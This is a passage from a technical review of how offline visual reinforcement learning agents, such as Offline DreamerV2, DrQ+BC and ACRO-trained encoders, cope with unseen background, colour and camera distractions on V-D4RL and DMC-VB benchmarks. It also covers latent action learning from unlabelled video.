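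Distraction A provides a second test, because these agents had not seen it either. Under A, Offline DreamerV2's corrected figures are 89, 69 and 40 per cent. At low and moderate severity, they are 24 points higher than under B. Two distractions of the same nominal severity can therefore reduce performance by very different amounts, and a figure like "70 per cent retained" depends heavily on which one the experimenters drew. Averaging over the six training runs does not remove this dependence, because the runs vary the training but not the scenes. Ecosyste.ms' *v-d4rl*, a copy of the project's public instructions, gives a single random seed for all data generation.

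The world-model agent's scores are also noisy. The distraction results have no error bars, but the clean score of 287 has a standard deviation of 130 over the six runs. This gives a standard error of about 53 points and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 150 to 420. The average also doesn't show whether every run lost a third of its score or four runs lost nothing and two failed, which matters to anyone who has to deploy one trained agent.

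Even so, DrQ+BC's drop in score from 791 to 11 is far too large to be chance, because its clean score varied by only 56 points between runs.

### What DrQ+BC learns from a familiar distraction

DrQ+BC performed well under distractions that were in its training data. When a quarter of its training images showed distraction A, it scored between 768 and 779 under A at all three severities, compared with 5 points or fewer when none did. When all its training images were distracted, it scored between 861 and 867, more than the 791 that the agent trained on clean images scored in the clean scene.

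Severity made almost no difference to these scores. So even the severe version of A leaves enough of the cheetah's body visible for nearly perfect control. When the clean-trained agent scores 1 point under the same distraction, the information it needs is in the image, and its encoder fails to extract it. (Strictly, this holds only for A. Nobody trained an agent on B, which might hide more of the body.)

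The agents trained on 100 per cent distracted images scored 42, 9 and 4 in the clean scene. For an agent that has seen only distraction A, that scene is no easier than any other new one. DrQ+BC had learned to run only with the distraction in view, so removing it changed the picture as much as adding it to a clean scene would have.

Adding a second scene helped a little. With a quarter of the images distracted, the score under B rose from 11 to 87 at low severity (about 11 per cent of the agent's clean score after correction), but only from 5 to 13 at high severity. Training on two scenes encourages the encoder to ignore whatever differs between them, but a third scene can differ in many other ways.

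### Where the world model fails as well

Lu and colleagues describe Offline DreamerV2 as generalising reasonably well, especially after training with low or moderate distractions. But the agent trained only on severely distracted images generalised poorly. It earned 254 points under its own distraction, 52 under B and 32 in the clean scene. Random actions earn 42, so it kept about 5 per cent of its skill under B and none in the clean scene, which is hardly better than DrQ+BC.

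This failure is odd because transfer between the same two scenes worked better in the other direction. An agent that trained in the clean scene and then faced severe distraction A scored 141, or 40 per cent of its clean score after correction. An agent that trained under A and then faced the clean scene scored less than random. The difference between the images is the same in both cases. Any account of the world model's robustness should explain this asymmetry, and the published one does not. A fixed photographic background may contain more incidental cues for the encoder than a plain sky does, but no experiment has tested this.

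Varied recordings did not teach Offline DreamerV2 to separate the task from its surroundings. Averaged over the three severities, it scored 153 under distraction B after training on clean images alone. It scored 118, 116 and 125 after training with 25, 50 and 75 per cent distracted images, and 131 with distracted images alone. Training on distraction A did not improve its scores even under A. With a quarter of its images showing A, it scored 220, 191 and 101 at the three severities, while agents that had never seen A scored 259, 210 and 141.

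These differences are too small to prove that mixing does harm. If each score has a standard error of about 50 points, as the clean one does, the averages above have a standard error of about 30. The table contains signs of noise this large. At high severity, the agents with 25, 50 and 75 per cent distracted images scored 246, 107 and 203 in the clean scene, and there is no obvious reason why an even mixture should do so much worse than the other two. However, the world model did not noticeably benefit from a second scene. Its best score in the experiment was 297, so random data may not allow much higher scores.

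### The decoded images

Lu and colleagues looked to the latent state to explain why a world model would handle a scene it has never seen. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder, the network that reconstructs the camera image, but the decoder can still turn any latent state into a picture that people can inspect.

They first took world models trained under one distraction and ran them on episodes with another. The decoder reproduced the background and colours from its training, which were wrong for the new scene, but in many cases it drew the walker in the correct pose. So the decoder had overfitted to one scene, while the latent state still held the body's posture, which the policy needs.

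This fits how the reconstruction loss works. The decoder can store a constant background in its weights, so the latent state can specialise in what changes from frame to frame, which is the walker's body. When the background is new, the encoder can still represent the image only in terms of the walker's poses.

A second set of pictures shows what may go wrong with mixed data. The world model was trained on two distractions and tested on a third. Partway through the episode, the decoded walker changed colour and the background switched from one training scene to the other. The pose also became confused. With two scenes in the data, the latent state has to record which one the agent is in, and neither is correct for a third scene. Lu and colleagues think this is probably why mixtures often transferred worse than single distractions. The explanation makes sense, but the differences it explains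 are within the noise.

The decoded images are limited evidence because they are a few examples chosen by eye. A decoder trained only on walkers will produce a believable walker from almost any input, so a sharp image is not evidence unless its pose matches the real one. A stronger test would measure the error in the joint angles over many frames, which would be easy because the simulator provides the true angles.

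The evidence also covers only the world model. DrQ+BC has no decoder, but one could train a small network to predict the cheetah's joint angles from the output of its frozen encoder. If the prediction failed under a new background, the encoder would have lost the pose; otherwise, the pose would still be there in some form and the policy would be at fault. Without this test, the pictures show that a world model's latent state can retain the pose when the background changes, but not that the model-free encoder loses it.

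The explanation is also too broad. Lu and colleagues say that world models trained on a single distraction transfer best, which is true at low and moderate severity, but at high severity such a model scored no better than chance in the clean scene.

### Does the reconstruction loss help or hurt?

They credited the world model's self-supervised training, which relies heavily on reconstruction. But they also expected versions of DreamerV2 without reconstruction to do even better, because those had been robust to distractions elsewhere. So it is unclear which part of the training they thought explained the result.

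*Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same walker recordings. The method first trains a world model on recordings that include the actions. This model is similar to Dreamer's and also uses a reconstruction loss. The method then freezes the model and uses it to train a policy on expert videos without actions. The policy learns to produce the actions that make each video most likely under the model. The expert videos in this test were clean, so a model trained on distracted recordings was applied to a scene that was not in its training data.

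When the world model was trained on clean random data, the final policy scored 124 points with the walker. With distracted random data, it scored 47, 39 and 42 at the three severities, no better than random actions. Adding clean recordings to the distracted data raised the score to 127. *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* describes the failure on distracted data as expected because a model with a reconstruction loss does not easily handle distractions.

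Offline DreamerV2 had scored 294 on nearly the same transfer, from lightly distracted random data to the clean scene. The results probably differ because the two methods use the world model differently. Offline DreamerV2's policy only reads the latent state. Action inference also depends on how well the model accounts for every pixel of the video, so a background the model cannot reconstruct makes that calculation unreliable even if the latent state has the right pose. If so, reconstruction may be harmless for training an encoder but harmful when a method relies on the reconstructed image. However, the two world models also differ in their details, and nobody has tested this explanation.

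Later results give little support to the idea that reconstruction alone makes an encoder robust. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) tested encoders pretrained in several ways, including as autoencoders, and found no benefit.

### Two agents, two tasks

The comparison between the agents has a more basic problem. They differed not only in whether they had a world model but in almost everything else:

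| | Offline DreamerV2 | DrQ+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Walker | Cheetah |
| Data | Random | Medium-expert |
| Steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Image size | 64 × 64 | 84 × 84 |
| Clean score | 287 | 791 |

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they gave each agent data on which it excelled. This was sensible for their main purpose, setting baselines for future work. But it is a poor basis for concluding in general that model-free agents are brittle and world models are not, a conclusion they came close to drawing when they named the generalisation of model-free methods as an open problem.

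An agent that scores only 287 points without distractions is a poor walker, and crude behaviour may withstand visual distortion better than skilled behaviour does. Fast running needs precisely timed torques, so a small error in the perceived pose can cause a fall. A related test in the same paper, in which the agents controlled walkers with longer or shorter legs than any in the training data, shows how misleading retained return can be when one agent is weak. Offline DreamerV2, trained on random data, went from 244 points to 249 and so "retained" 102 per cent. DrQ+BC, trained on medium-expert data, went from 908 to 651 and retained 72 per cent. Offline DreamerV2 looks more robust by this measure, but DrQ+BC still scored more than twice as many points on the altered walkers.

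The choice of tasks matters too, because the two reward functions treat failure differently. The cheetah's reward is proportional to its forward speed, so a cheetah that stands still earns nothing. The walker earns something just for being upright. In the Control Suite's reward formula, a walker that stands perfectly still at full height collects a sixth of the maximum, or 167 points an episode. Imagine that a new background leaves both agents able to keep their balance but unable to move forward. The cheetah's retained return would be zero. The walker's corrected figure would be

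(167 − 42) / (287 − 42) = 0.51

which is more than Offline DreamerV2 actually retained at moderate severity. Its distracted walkers may have been walking badly, or they may have been standing around. The average return cannot tell us which, and a plot of forward speed would have settled it.

The walker was not necessarily the easier task, though. When Stone and colleagues trained agents amid mild static distractions, the score of one of their better agents fell more on the walker (from 648 without distractions to 128) than on the cheetah (from 538 to 220). Their experiment measures learning amid distractions rather than transfer to new ones, so it does not establish which task was easier either, but it leaves the direction of the bias uncertain.

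The type of data may be even more important. Random recordings show the walker tumbling, lying down and flailing, so after a mistake the agent usually ends up in a posture it has seen before. Medium-expert recordings show a cheetah running. If a new background causes one wrong torque and the cheetah trips, DrQ+BC faces an unfamiliar posture in front of an unfamiliar background, and its errors compound. A model-free agent trained on more varied data might recover, while a world model trained only on good running might not. The apparent benefit of a world model would then be due to the random data.

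The remaining differences are harder to judge. DrQ+BC's dataset had ten times as many steps, but more data from a single scene doesn't help an encoder learn which parts of that scene it can ignore. Offline DreamerV2 receives smaller images, which slightly blur the background's texture, and this might help. Memory is another relevant design difference. When one frame is hard to read, Offline DreamerV2's recurrent network can carry over an estimate of the pose from earlier frames and actions, while DrQ+BC has only the last three frames.

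It is also unclear which distractions lowered the scores, because the results are not broken down by background, colour and camera. For DrQ+BC, the background alone could be enough, since even a faint new background halved the scores of the clean-trained agents that Stone and colleagues tested. The V-D4RL results therefore provide little evidence of how a new body colour alone, or a slightly displaced camera alone, would affect either agent.

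### The matched test that is missing

Swapping the datasets would not help, because a fair test needs data from which both agents learn something useful. On random walker data, DrQ+BC scores 55 points, only 13 more than random actions, which leaves little room for distractions to lower its score. On medium-expert cheetah data, Offline DreamerV2 scores only about 100.

The mixed datasets meet this condition. Offline DreamerV2 scores 565 and DrQ+BC 287 with the walker, and 616 and 448 with the cheetah. The cheetah data look especially suitable because the results are consistent, with standard deviations of 10 and 36 over the six runs, so even a 50-point drop would be noticeable. Mixed data also contain both clumsy and skilful movement, so neither agent would encounter stumbling for the first time during the test. Another candidate is the larger set of medium walker data, with 500,000 steps,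 where the clean scores are 613 and 510.

In such a test, both agents would learn from the same recordings at the same image size and then be tested on the same new scenes, ideally dozens, with one kind of distraction at a time. If Offline DreamerV2 still kept half its score and DrQ+BC still lost all of its score, the difference would have to come from the agents. If both scores collapsed, the 2022 result would probably be due to the walker or the random data. A third agent, DrQ+BC with a reconstruction loss added to its encoder, would help separate the effect of reconstructing images from that of having a world model.

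Ortiz and colleagues point out that the publicly released datasets cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of body, controller and distraction. *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* reports that the distracted recordings consist of random data for the walker, and medium and expert data for the cheetah. There are no distracted mixed data, so nobody can repeat the full experiment, with its different proportions, without generating new recordings.

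The most informative part of the experiment, however, needs no recordings with distractions. The agents train on clean images alone, so this part requires only the clean mixed data and a simulator that adds distractions during the test. Both are public, and the data are available in both image sizes. At the training times Lu and colleagues report, six runs of each agent on the walker's mixed data would take about 70 hours on a single V100 GPU.

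Even so, no later study appears to have made this comparison. *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reused the distracted cheetah data, but only to compare DrQ+BC with and without a separately pretrained encoder. DrQ+BC was much more robust with the pretrained encoder, which suggests that the brittleness in the first experiment is not a fixed property of model-free agents. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Visual Distractions via Domain Adversarial Training* (Chang et al., 2024) extended the distracted recordings to more locomotion tasks to test a new training method.

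The best data for a matched test now come from Ortiz and colleagues. They recorded the walker, the cheetah and the humanoid with no distractions, static distractions and moving distractions, at several skill levels, including mixed. Each dataset has a million steps. They tested behavioural cloning and a model-free agent similar to DrQ+BC, but no agent that learns its policy inside a world model.

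The closest to a matched comparison is an online experiment by Park and colleagues, which tested DreamerV3 and DrQ-v2 on the same tasks with the same unseen distractions. With the walker, DreamerV3 averaged 796 points and DrQ-v2 averaged 732. With the cheetah, DrQ-v2 was slightly ahead, at 379 to 364. A world model may therefore help with the walker but not the cheetah, and the world-model agent in the 2022 test controlled the walker. The gaps are also much smaller than the 2022 gap of 70 per cent against 1, perhaps partly because the distractions came one at a time and included mild ones, such as a lamp in a different place. Each agent also collected its own data, so this experiment cannot show how they would compare on a fixed dataset.

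## Which training objectives make an encoder ignore the background

The 2022 comparison changed the agent, the task and the data at once. A narrower experiment keeps the rest of the agent fixed and changes only the loss that trains the encoder. Islam and colleagues did this to test their own objective, ACRO, and found that it ignored the background better than most of the alternatives they tried. Ortiz and colleagues compared a different set of objectives on DMC-VB, their larger dataset, and found that none improved on plain behavioural cloning. These results conflict less than they seem to, and neither supports the idea that training an encoder to reconstruct the image makes it robust.

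### Predicting an action from two images

ACRO (Agent-Centric Representations for Offline RL) trains the encoder φ before any policy exists. It takes an image x_t from the recordings and a later image x_{t+k}, encodes both, and trains a small network to predict the action that the agent took at the time of the first image. The loss is

−ln P(a_t | φ(x_t), φ(x_{t+k}))

where k is a random number from 1 to 15. A network that infers an action from the images before and after it is an inverse dynamics model. It is a multi-step model if the second image can lie more than one step ahead. After 100,000 steps of this training, Islam and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a policy on its output with TD3+BC, the method from which DrQ+BC takes its cloning term.

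The background can help with this prediction only if it carries information about the action. A video that plays regardless of the walker's torques carries none, and Bayes' rule makes this precise. With x for the first image, x' for the later one and π for the policy that made the recordings,

P(a | x, x') = P(x' | x, a) π(a | x) / Σ_b P(x' | x, b) π(b | x)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Since the agent's state s and the exogenous part e evolve separately, the first factor splits into three:

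P(x' | x, a) = P(s' | s, a) P(e' | e) q(x' | s', e')

Here q is the probability of the image given what is in the scene. The last two factors are the same for every action, so they cancel. If the recording policy also looked only at s, the result is

P(a | x, x') = P(s' | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b P(s' | s, b) π(b | s)

and e has disappeared.

Suppose the recorded controller pushes the walker's leg forwards or backwards equally often. Five steps later, the foot is in front of the body with probability 0.8 after a forward push and 0.2 after a backward one. Meanwhile, a cloud drifts out of view with probability 0.3, whatever the walker does. If the later image shows the foot in front and no cloud, the probability of a forward push is

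(0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.8

which is what the foot alone would have given.

This proves that the encoder can discard the background without predicting the action less accurately, but not that it will, because an encoder that keeps the background can predict the action just as well. AC-State, an earlier multi-step inverse method, therefore limits the encoder's output to a set of discrete codes, which restricts how much irrelevant detail it can keep. ACRO drops this restriction. With a finite dataset, keeping the background may even lower the training loss, because a background video that appears in only one episode identifies that episode, and a large network could memorise the actions in it.

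### When the recorded controller reacted to the scene

The proof needs a recording policy that ignored the exogenous part. Suppose instead that the controller pushed forwards 90 per cent of the time whenever a cloud was in view. The same calculation now gives

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97

for images that start with a cloud. The cloud has become evidence about the action, so training encourages the encoder to keep it.

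The controllers behind V-D4RL read joint positions, so they meet the assumption that the recording policy ignores visual noise. People often don't meet it. For example, a driver may slow down to look at an accident on the other side of the motorway, though it has no bearing on the task, and an encoder trained on that driver's recordings would learn to encode accidents too. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) tested this with AC-State and found that the encoder did not become invariant to the noise if the recording policy depended even partly on it. The paper proposes an agent that collects its own data by seeking as much influence over its environment as possible, which an offline agent cannot do.

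A distraction can also vary together with what the agent controls, as the clouds in *Sonic* do. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) notes that multi-step inverse models remain vulnerable to this because they rely on whatever variation the recorded actions contain. Its proposed method removes the correlation by taking random actions, which requires interacting with the environment.

The theory gives weaker support for the claim that the encoder keeps everything the policy needs. The proof that AC-State recovers all of s assumes finitely many states and deterministic transitions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out that these assumptions exclude continuous control, which includes the walker. The evidence that ACRO keeps the walker's full posture is therefore experimental.

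### Why one step is not enough

An inverse model that is given only consecutive images can also ignore the background, but it may discard part of the agent's state. Islam and colleagues give an example equivalent to four rooms in a circle, numbered 0 to 3. The agent can stay, move to the next room or stop. Only stopping in room 2 gives a reward, which is one point.

The encoder only has to distinguish even rooms from odd ones to infer the last action from consecutive images. An agent that was in an even room moved if it is now in an odd room, and stayed if it is still in an even one. So the encoder can give rooms 0 and 2 the same vector without increasing its loss. In the example's recordings, three episodes end with the agent stopping in an even room, twice in room 0 and once in room 2. If the policy receives the same vector for both rooms, the estimated reward for stopping there is a third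 of a point, and the estimated immediate reward for any other action is zero. An agent that starts in room 0 may therefore stop at once and earn nothing.

With images two steps apart, the shortcut fails. An agent that starts in room 0 and is still there two steps later began by staying, while one that has reached room 2 began by moving. The encoder has to separate the two rooms to predict the first action. (A one-step model can also cheat if the image displays the last action, as a car's brake light does.)

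Looking further ahead also makes the encoder keep information about objects that the agent can move. When a robot hand reaches for a block, two consecutive images of its joints are enough to infer the latest movement. Knowing where the block was helps to infer the first movement from an image several steps later. Islam and colleagues checked this in small grid worlds where the agent pushes or pulls a block. A classifier that received only the encoder's output located the agent with at least 94 per cent accuracy and the block with over 99 per cent. Its accuracy for the exogenous noise was 6.2 per cent on a 16-cell grid and 1.6 per cent on a 64-cell grid, which matches guessing a cell at random.

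### How a richer encoding can upset value learning

Exogenous information can make an agent fragile in new scenes and can also interfere with learning in familiar ones. Value learning based on the Bellman equation works well only if the network can represent each new training target. A set of value functions is Bellman complete if the target computed from any function in the set also belongs to the set. Combined with sufficiently varied data, this property guarantees that many offline methods converge.

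Value functions that depend only on s and the action have this property, because s and the action determine the reward and the distribution of the next s. Islam and colleagues prove that an encoder can lose the property if it keeps some extra information along with s. Their counterexample amounts to a lamp in the background of a task where the agent has only one action and never receives any reward. The lamp either stays on or switches on and off at every step. The encoder records whether the lamp is currently lit but not whether it blinks.

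Suppose the current value estimate is wrong, with 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one. Leaving out the discount, the next targets are:

| Lamp now | Target if steady | Target if blinking |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | 1 | 0 |
| Dark | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an encoder records whether a lamp in the background is lit, but not whether it blinks. A lit lamp that blinks and one that stays on need different targets, but the encoder gives both the same vector, so no function of that vector can fit both targets. This problem would not arise if the encoder ignored the lamp or also recorded whether it blinks. The harm comes from keeping part of the background without the information needed to predict how that part will change. In principle, a world model's training discourages this, because its latent state has to predict its own future.

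The example shows that the guarantee can fail, but learning can still succeed. With equal numbers of steady and blinking lamps and a discount factor below 1, averaging the conflicting targets would still bring every estimate to zero, the correct value. Discarding as much as possible is also unsafe, because an encoder that merges states with different best actions can't represent the right values.

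### Pasted images, changing videos and nine bodies

Without distractions, ACRO averaged 416 points over twelve V-D4RL datasets. An encoder trained through the critic, as in DrQ+BC, averaged 364, and a one-step inverse model averaged 288. These baselines did not include behavioral cloning. In Lu and colleagues' tests, cloning averaged 498 over the eight walker and cheetah datasets. ACRO averaged 558 on the same eight, though the training set-ups differ. On the cheetah expert data, cloning scored 674 and ACRO 451.

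Islam and colleagues then added exogenous information to the images. In the milder versions, they pasted an unrelated photograph into a corner or beside the scene, with a new photograph for each episode, or played the same video behind the agent in all episodes. In the harder versions, the whole background was a new photograph or video in each episode. The most unusual dataset shows nine bodies in a three-by-three grid. The recorded actions control only one of them, and the other eight move at random. An encoder trained to reconstruct this image must use most of its capacity on the eight irrelevant bodies. Training with an inverse model encourages the encoder to single out the controlled body, because only that body's movements reveal the recorded action.

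ACRO achieved the highest returns in all three of the harder versions, and new videos lowered the scores most. The returns are in graphs, but Islam and colleagues also give figures for how similar an encoder's output remains when only the background changes. The comparison includes DRIML, a contrastive method that trains an encoder to tell successive images from unrelated ones. Higher numbers mean that the background has less influence:

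| Background in the recordings | DRIML | DrQ | ACRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video for all episodes | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| New photograph each episode | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| New video each episode | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

ACRO's advantage appears when the background differs between episodes. With a single video, the critic-trained encoder was slightly less sensitive to the background than ACRO's. This suggests that ACRO needs varied recordings to become robust, as expected, since its loss allows the encoder to discard the background but doesn't require it to.

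The clearest numbers for the pasted photograph come from four Atari games. Each observation had a small photograph at its side, and the photograph changed every episode. The policy was a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from past observations, past actions and a desired return.

| Game | One-step inverse | DRIML | AC-State | ACRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3.8 | 1.0 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
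| Pong | 8.6 | −20.0 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| Qbert | 536 | 278 | 388 | 657 |
| Seaquest | 274 | 94 | 985 | 972 |

The two multi-step methods score similarly except in Qbert, where scores vary widely between runs, so AC-State's discrete codes seem to add little in these games. One-step prediction scores much lower in Breakout and Seaquest.

Islam and colleagues do not say whether the photographs and videos in the test episodes were absent from the training data. If they also appeared in training, these experiments measure only learning in the presence of visual distractions.

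### Cloning sets the standard on DMC-VB

Ortiz and colleagues tested on unseen distractions. Each of their million-step datasets for the walker, cheetah and humanoid contains about 2,000 episodes. The distracted versions change the background, the body's colour and the camera position together. The backgrounds are computer-generated scenes of falling objects, shown as still images or videos. Test episodes use new distractions from the same distribution as the training ones.

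The comparison covers five ways to obtain an encoder that turns three stacked images into 64 numbers:

- In plain cloning, the encoder and the policy learn together to reproduce the recorded actions.
- An inverse dynamics model predicts the action from two consecutive observations.
- A forward model predicts the next encoded observation from the current one and the action.
- An autoencoder learns to redraw the images.
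- DINO is a general-purpose image encoder that other researchers had already trained on ordinary photographs.

Ortiz and colleagues freeze the last four encoders and train a policy on top by behavior cloning. They also test TD3-BC, a model-free agent that learns its encoder and policy together.

Each pair in the table gives the average return of agents trained and tested without distractions, then that of agents trained and tested with moving distractions. The pairs don't measure retained return, because the two numbers in each come from different trained agents.

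| Data | Cloning | Inverse | Autoencoder | DINO | Forward | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 529 / 524 | 517 / 518 | 529 / 369 | 428 / 33 | 371 / 41 | 502 / 461 |
| Walker, expert | 948 / 913 | 947 / 883 | 932 / 294 | 594 / 33 | 59 / 33 | 950 / 881 |
| Cheetah, medium | 460 / 417 | 458 / 420 | 462 / 278 | 4 / 17 | 189 / 32 | 462 / 421 |
| Cheetah, expert | 861 / 329 | 824 / 250 | 543 / 228 | 254 / 120 | 155 / 13 | 866 / 288 |
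| Humanoid, medium | 406 / 238 | 388 / 211 | 205 / 37 | 117 / 16 | 84 / 2 | 339 / 147 |
| Humanoid, expert | 587 / 82 | 428 / 61 | 57 / 13 | 36 / 9 | 24 / 2 | 364 / 29 |

Plain cloning did best overall. The inverse model matched it on most walker and cheetah data but scored lower on the humanoid's expert data. TD3-BC never clearly beat cloning. A few of its scores are higher, although Ortiz and colleagues write that none are, but the largest gap, 797 to 741 on combined expert and medium walker data without distractions, is not large relative to the standard errors of 56 and 24. These errors reflect variation between 30 test episodes but not between training runs. The scores are each agent's best during training, so they overstate every method's performance.

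With the walker, cloning and TD3-BC, neither of which has a world model, did almost as well under unseen distractions as without any. DrQ+BC, by contrast, collapsed in 2022, after seeing one or two scenes in training, while these agents had seen many. The encoders also learn differently. Only the critics train DrQ+BC's encoder, whereas Ortiz and colleagues found it important to train TD3-BC's encoder with the policy's loss, which includes the cloning term.

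Varied backgrounds are not always enough, as the cheetah and humanoid results show. With expert data for the cheetah, a policy given the true state instead of images scored 890, while cloning from distracted images scored 329. The same cloning scored 417 with medium data, even though those demonstrations are worse. The humanoid also scored higher with medium data (238) than with expert data (82). Ortiz and colleagues suspect that the medium recordings cover more postures, so a small mistake is less likely to leave the agent in a posture it has never seen. These results strengthen the doubt about the 2022 comparison, because its two agents learned from different kinds of data.

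Separate pretraining helped when good demonstrations were scarce. Ortiz and colleagues trained encoders on a full mixed-quality dataset, then cloned a policy from only 20 expert episodes. This worked better than cloning from the 20 episodes alone, especially with distractions. Encoders pretrained by cloning and by inverse dynamics performed about equally well. Adding the mixed-quality data directly to the expert episodes made cloning worse because the policy also imitated the poor actions.

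### Why ACRO and DMC-VB reach different verdicts

ACRO trains its inverse model on observations up to 15 steps apart, while the main DMC-VB experiments use observations one step apart. When Ortiz and colleagues tried longer gaps, the scores rose towards those of behavior cloning but did not exceed them.

If the recorded policy always takes the same action in the same state, the first image already determines the action, and the later image adds no information about it. Islam and colleagues prove that the multi-step inverse model then has the same best solution as cloning. Expert controllers are nearly this consistent. Even with a less consistent controller, an image from far in the future provides little information about the current torque, so the network has to rely mostly on the first image.

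Islam and colleagues' own experiments agree. They trained the encoder in three ways and used the same offline method for the policy each time:

| Encoder's training | Random data | Mixed data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRO | 83 ± 6 | 229 ± 50 | 526 ± 89 |
| One-step inverse | 95 ± 8 | 241 ± 10 | 188 ± 34 |
| Cloning | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 229 ± 65 | 497 ± 100 |

Cloning trains an encoder about as well as ACRO does on mixed and expert data, but ACRO does much better on random data. A random torque can't be predicted from the current image, so cloning teaches the encoder nothing, whereas ACRO can infer the torque from its effect on the next image. DMC-VB could not show this advantage because it trained a cloned policy on top of every pretrained encoder, and a policy that imitates random torques can't walk even with a good encoder. An inverse objective like ACRO's is most useful when the recorded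 actions are poor and rewards are available to improve on them.

The one-step model's failure on expert data is harder to explain. It can learn to predict actions the way cloning does, but it can also infer the torque from the difference between two consecutive images, and an encoder that specialises in this may leave out information the policy needs. The failure does not appear in DMC-VB, where the one-step model nearly matched cloning on expert walker data. Islam and colleagues suggest only that looking further ahead helps when the policy is skilled enough to preserve information over a long time.

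### Encoders that redraw the image and lose the body

Ortiz and colleagues tested what information each encoder had kept by freezing it and training two decoders on its output, one to reconstruct the images and one to recover the body's true state, such as its joint angles and speeds. V-D4RL included decoded pictures but not this measurement.

The encoders trained with cloning and inverse dynamics gave the worst reconstructions of the distracted images but the lowest state errors. The images decoded from their representations lacked the background objects and the body's true colour. The autoencoder gave the best reconstructions but had high state errors. DINO's results were similar to the autoencoder's, and the forward model had the highest state errors.

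The reconstruction loss explains the autoencoder's result. Three stacked images of 64 by 64 pixels contain 36,864 numbers, and the encoder has to compress them into 64. If the walker covers 5 per cent of the picture, an encoder that captures the background well but blurs the walker makes errors only in that 5 per cent. A slightly misplaced shin barely raises the loss, although it may decide whether the walker falls. If the background never changes, the encoder can use all 64 numbers for the body. This fits the autoencoder's scores on expert walker data, which were 932 without distractions and 294 with moving ones.

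However, a low state error does not fully explain good control. Ortiz and colleagues also trained an encoder to predict the true state directly, which is possible only because the simulator provides it. On the walker, this worked about as well as cloning. On the humanoid's expert data without distractions, it scored 116, compared with 587 for cloning. Speeds are especially hard to predict from images, and an average error over the whole state can hide a failure in the part that matters most for balance.

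### What remains of the case for world models

These results are evidence against reconstruction as a source of robustness. With the same data, network and policy-learning method, an encoder trained to reconstruct varied scenes performed much worse on new ones than an encoder trained to predict actions. If Offline DreamerV2 really is more robust than DrQ+BC, reconstruction is probably not the reason.

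The evidence on prediction is weaker. The forward model scored 59 on expert walker data without distractions, so its encoder failed even when the background did not change. Its loss compares one encoded observation with the next, and an encoder can satisfy this loss by keeping whatever is easiest to predict. Ortiz and colleagues use a slowly changing copy of the encoder to guard against this, but the high state errors suggest that the encoder still lost much of the information about the body. DreamerV2 also trains its latent state to predict rewards, which favors keeping that information.

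More importantly, neither study tested a full world-model agent. A frozen encoder with a behaviour-cloned policy does not test Offline DreamerV2's memory or its training in imagination. Offline DreamerV2's clearest success in 2022 also came after training only in the clean scene, where the decoder could memorise the background. The distracted DMC-VB agents trained on many backgrounds, which makes reconstruction harder. Training an autoencoder on clean recordings and testing it on new backgrounds would show whether reconstruction is harmless when the training scene never varies, but Ortiz and colleagues do not report that test.

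*CF-JEPA* (2026) combines action prediction with a world model by adding an inverse dynamics loss, which is used to separate what the agent can control from what it can't. The paper reports better robustness than with an ordinary inverse loss.

### Video without recorded actions

DMC-VB and V-D4RL contain an action for every step, but most video of people and machines has no action labels. Latent action models infer substitutes for the missing actions. An inverse model takes two successive frames and produces a vector, the latent action. A forward model then has to predict the second frame from the first frame and this vector. If the agent's movement is the only thing that changes, the vector will describe that movement. A policy can learn to predict these vectors from video, and a small set of recordings with real actions is then enough to learn how to translate them into torques.

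If the background moves, the latent action vector has to describe that movement too. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this hurts performance. The study recorded 5,000 episodes for each of four simulated tasks, with 60 background videos and changes of colour and camera position. LAPO, a standard latent action method, did worse than behaviour cloning on the few recordings that had action labels.

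They then improved LAPO without using labels in its pretraining. They let the inverse model look up to ten steps ahead, enlarged the latent action from 128 to 8,192 numbers, added data augmentation and stopped reconstructing the image. A linear readout then recovered the true actions with about an eighth of the previous error. But the policy's score at most doubled, and the policy remained only slightly better than one cloned from the labelled recordings. The enlarged latent action contained the true action along with a lot of background movement, and the policy had to learn to predict all of it.

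A small amount of supervision helped far more. Nikulin and colleagues used the 128 labelled episodes, about 2.5 per cent of the 5,000, while learning the latent actions as well as for the final translation. The average score was 0.44, more than four times LAPO's, on a scale where 1 is the score of cloning with all the action labels. When unseen videos played in the background, the supervised model also predicted actions better than an inverse model trained on the labelled episodes alone.

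The supervised model's encoder still kept the background, since the distracting videos reappeared when Nikulin and colleagues trained a decoder on the frozen encoder. The same test showed that a multi-step inverse model had removed them. Yet the inverse model generalised worse to new videos, probably because it had learned from so few labelled episodes. So an encoder that ignores the background in familiar scenes can still go wrong in unfamiliar ones, and the variety of backgrounds in training matters as well as the loss.

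Supervision can also come from signals other than actions. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) also lists optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between frames. *Segment to Focus* uses an existing image-segmentation model to mark which pixels belong to the agent, and penalises prediction errors only there. It reports scores relative to the expert that made the recordings. In its control tasks with visual distractions, LAPO scored 0.08 and a method with optical flow scored 0.09. The masks raised the score to 0.36, or 0.38 when the simulator supplied perfect masks. Action labels gave 0.57, although a linear readout recovered the true actions about equally well with masks or labels. The paper suggests that latent actions learned from labels may hold up better once the policy's own mistakes lead it into situations outside the recordings.

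## Making model-free agents more robust: augmentation, synthetic data and adversarial training

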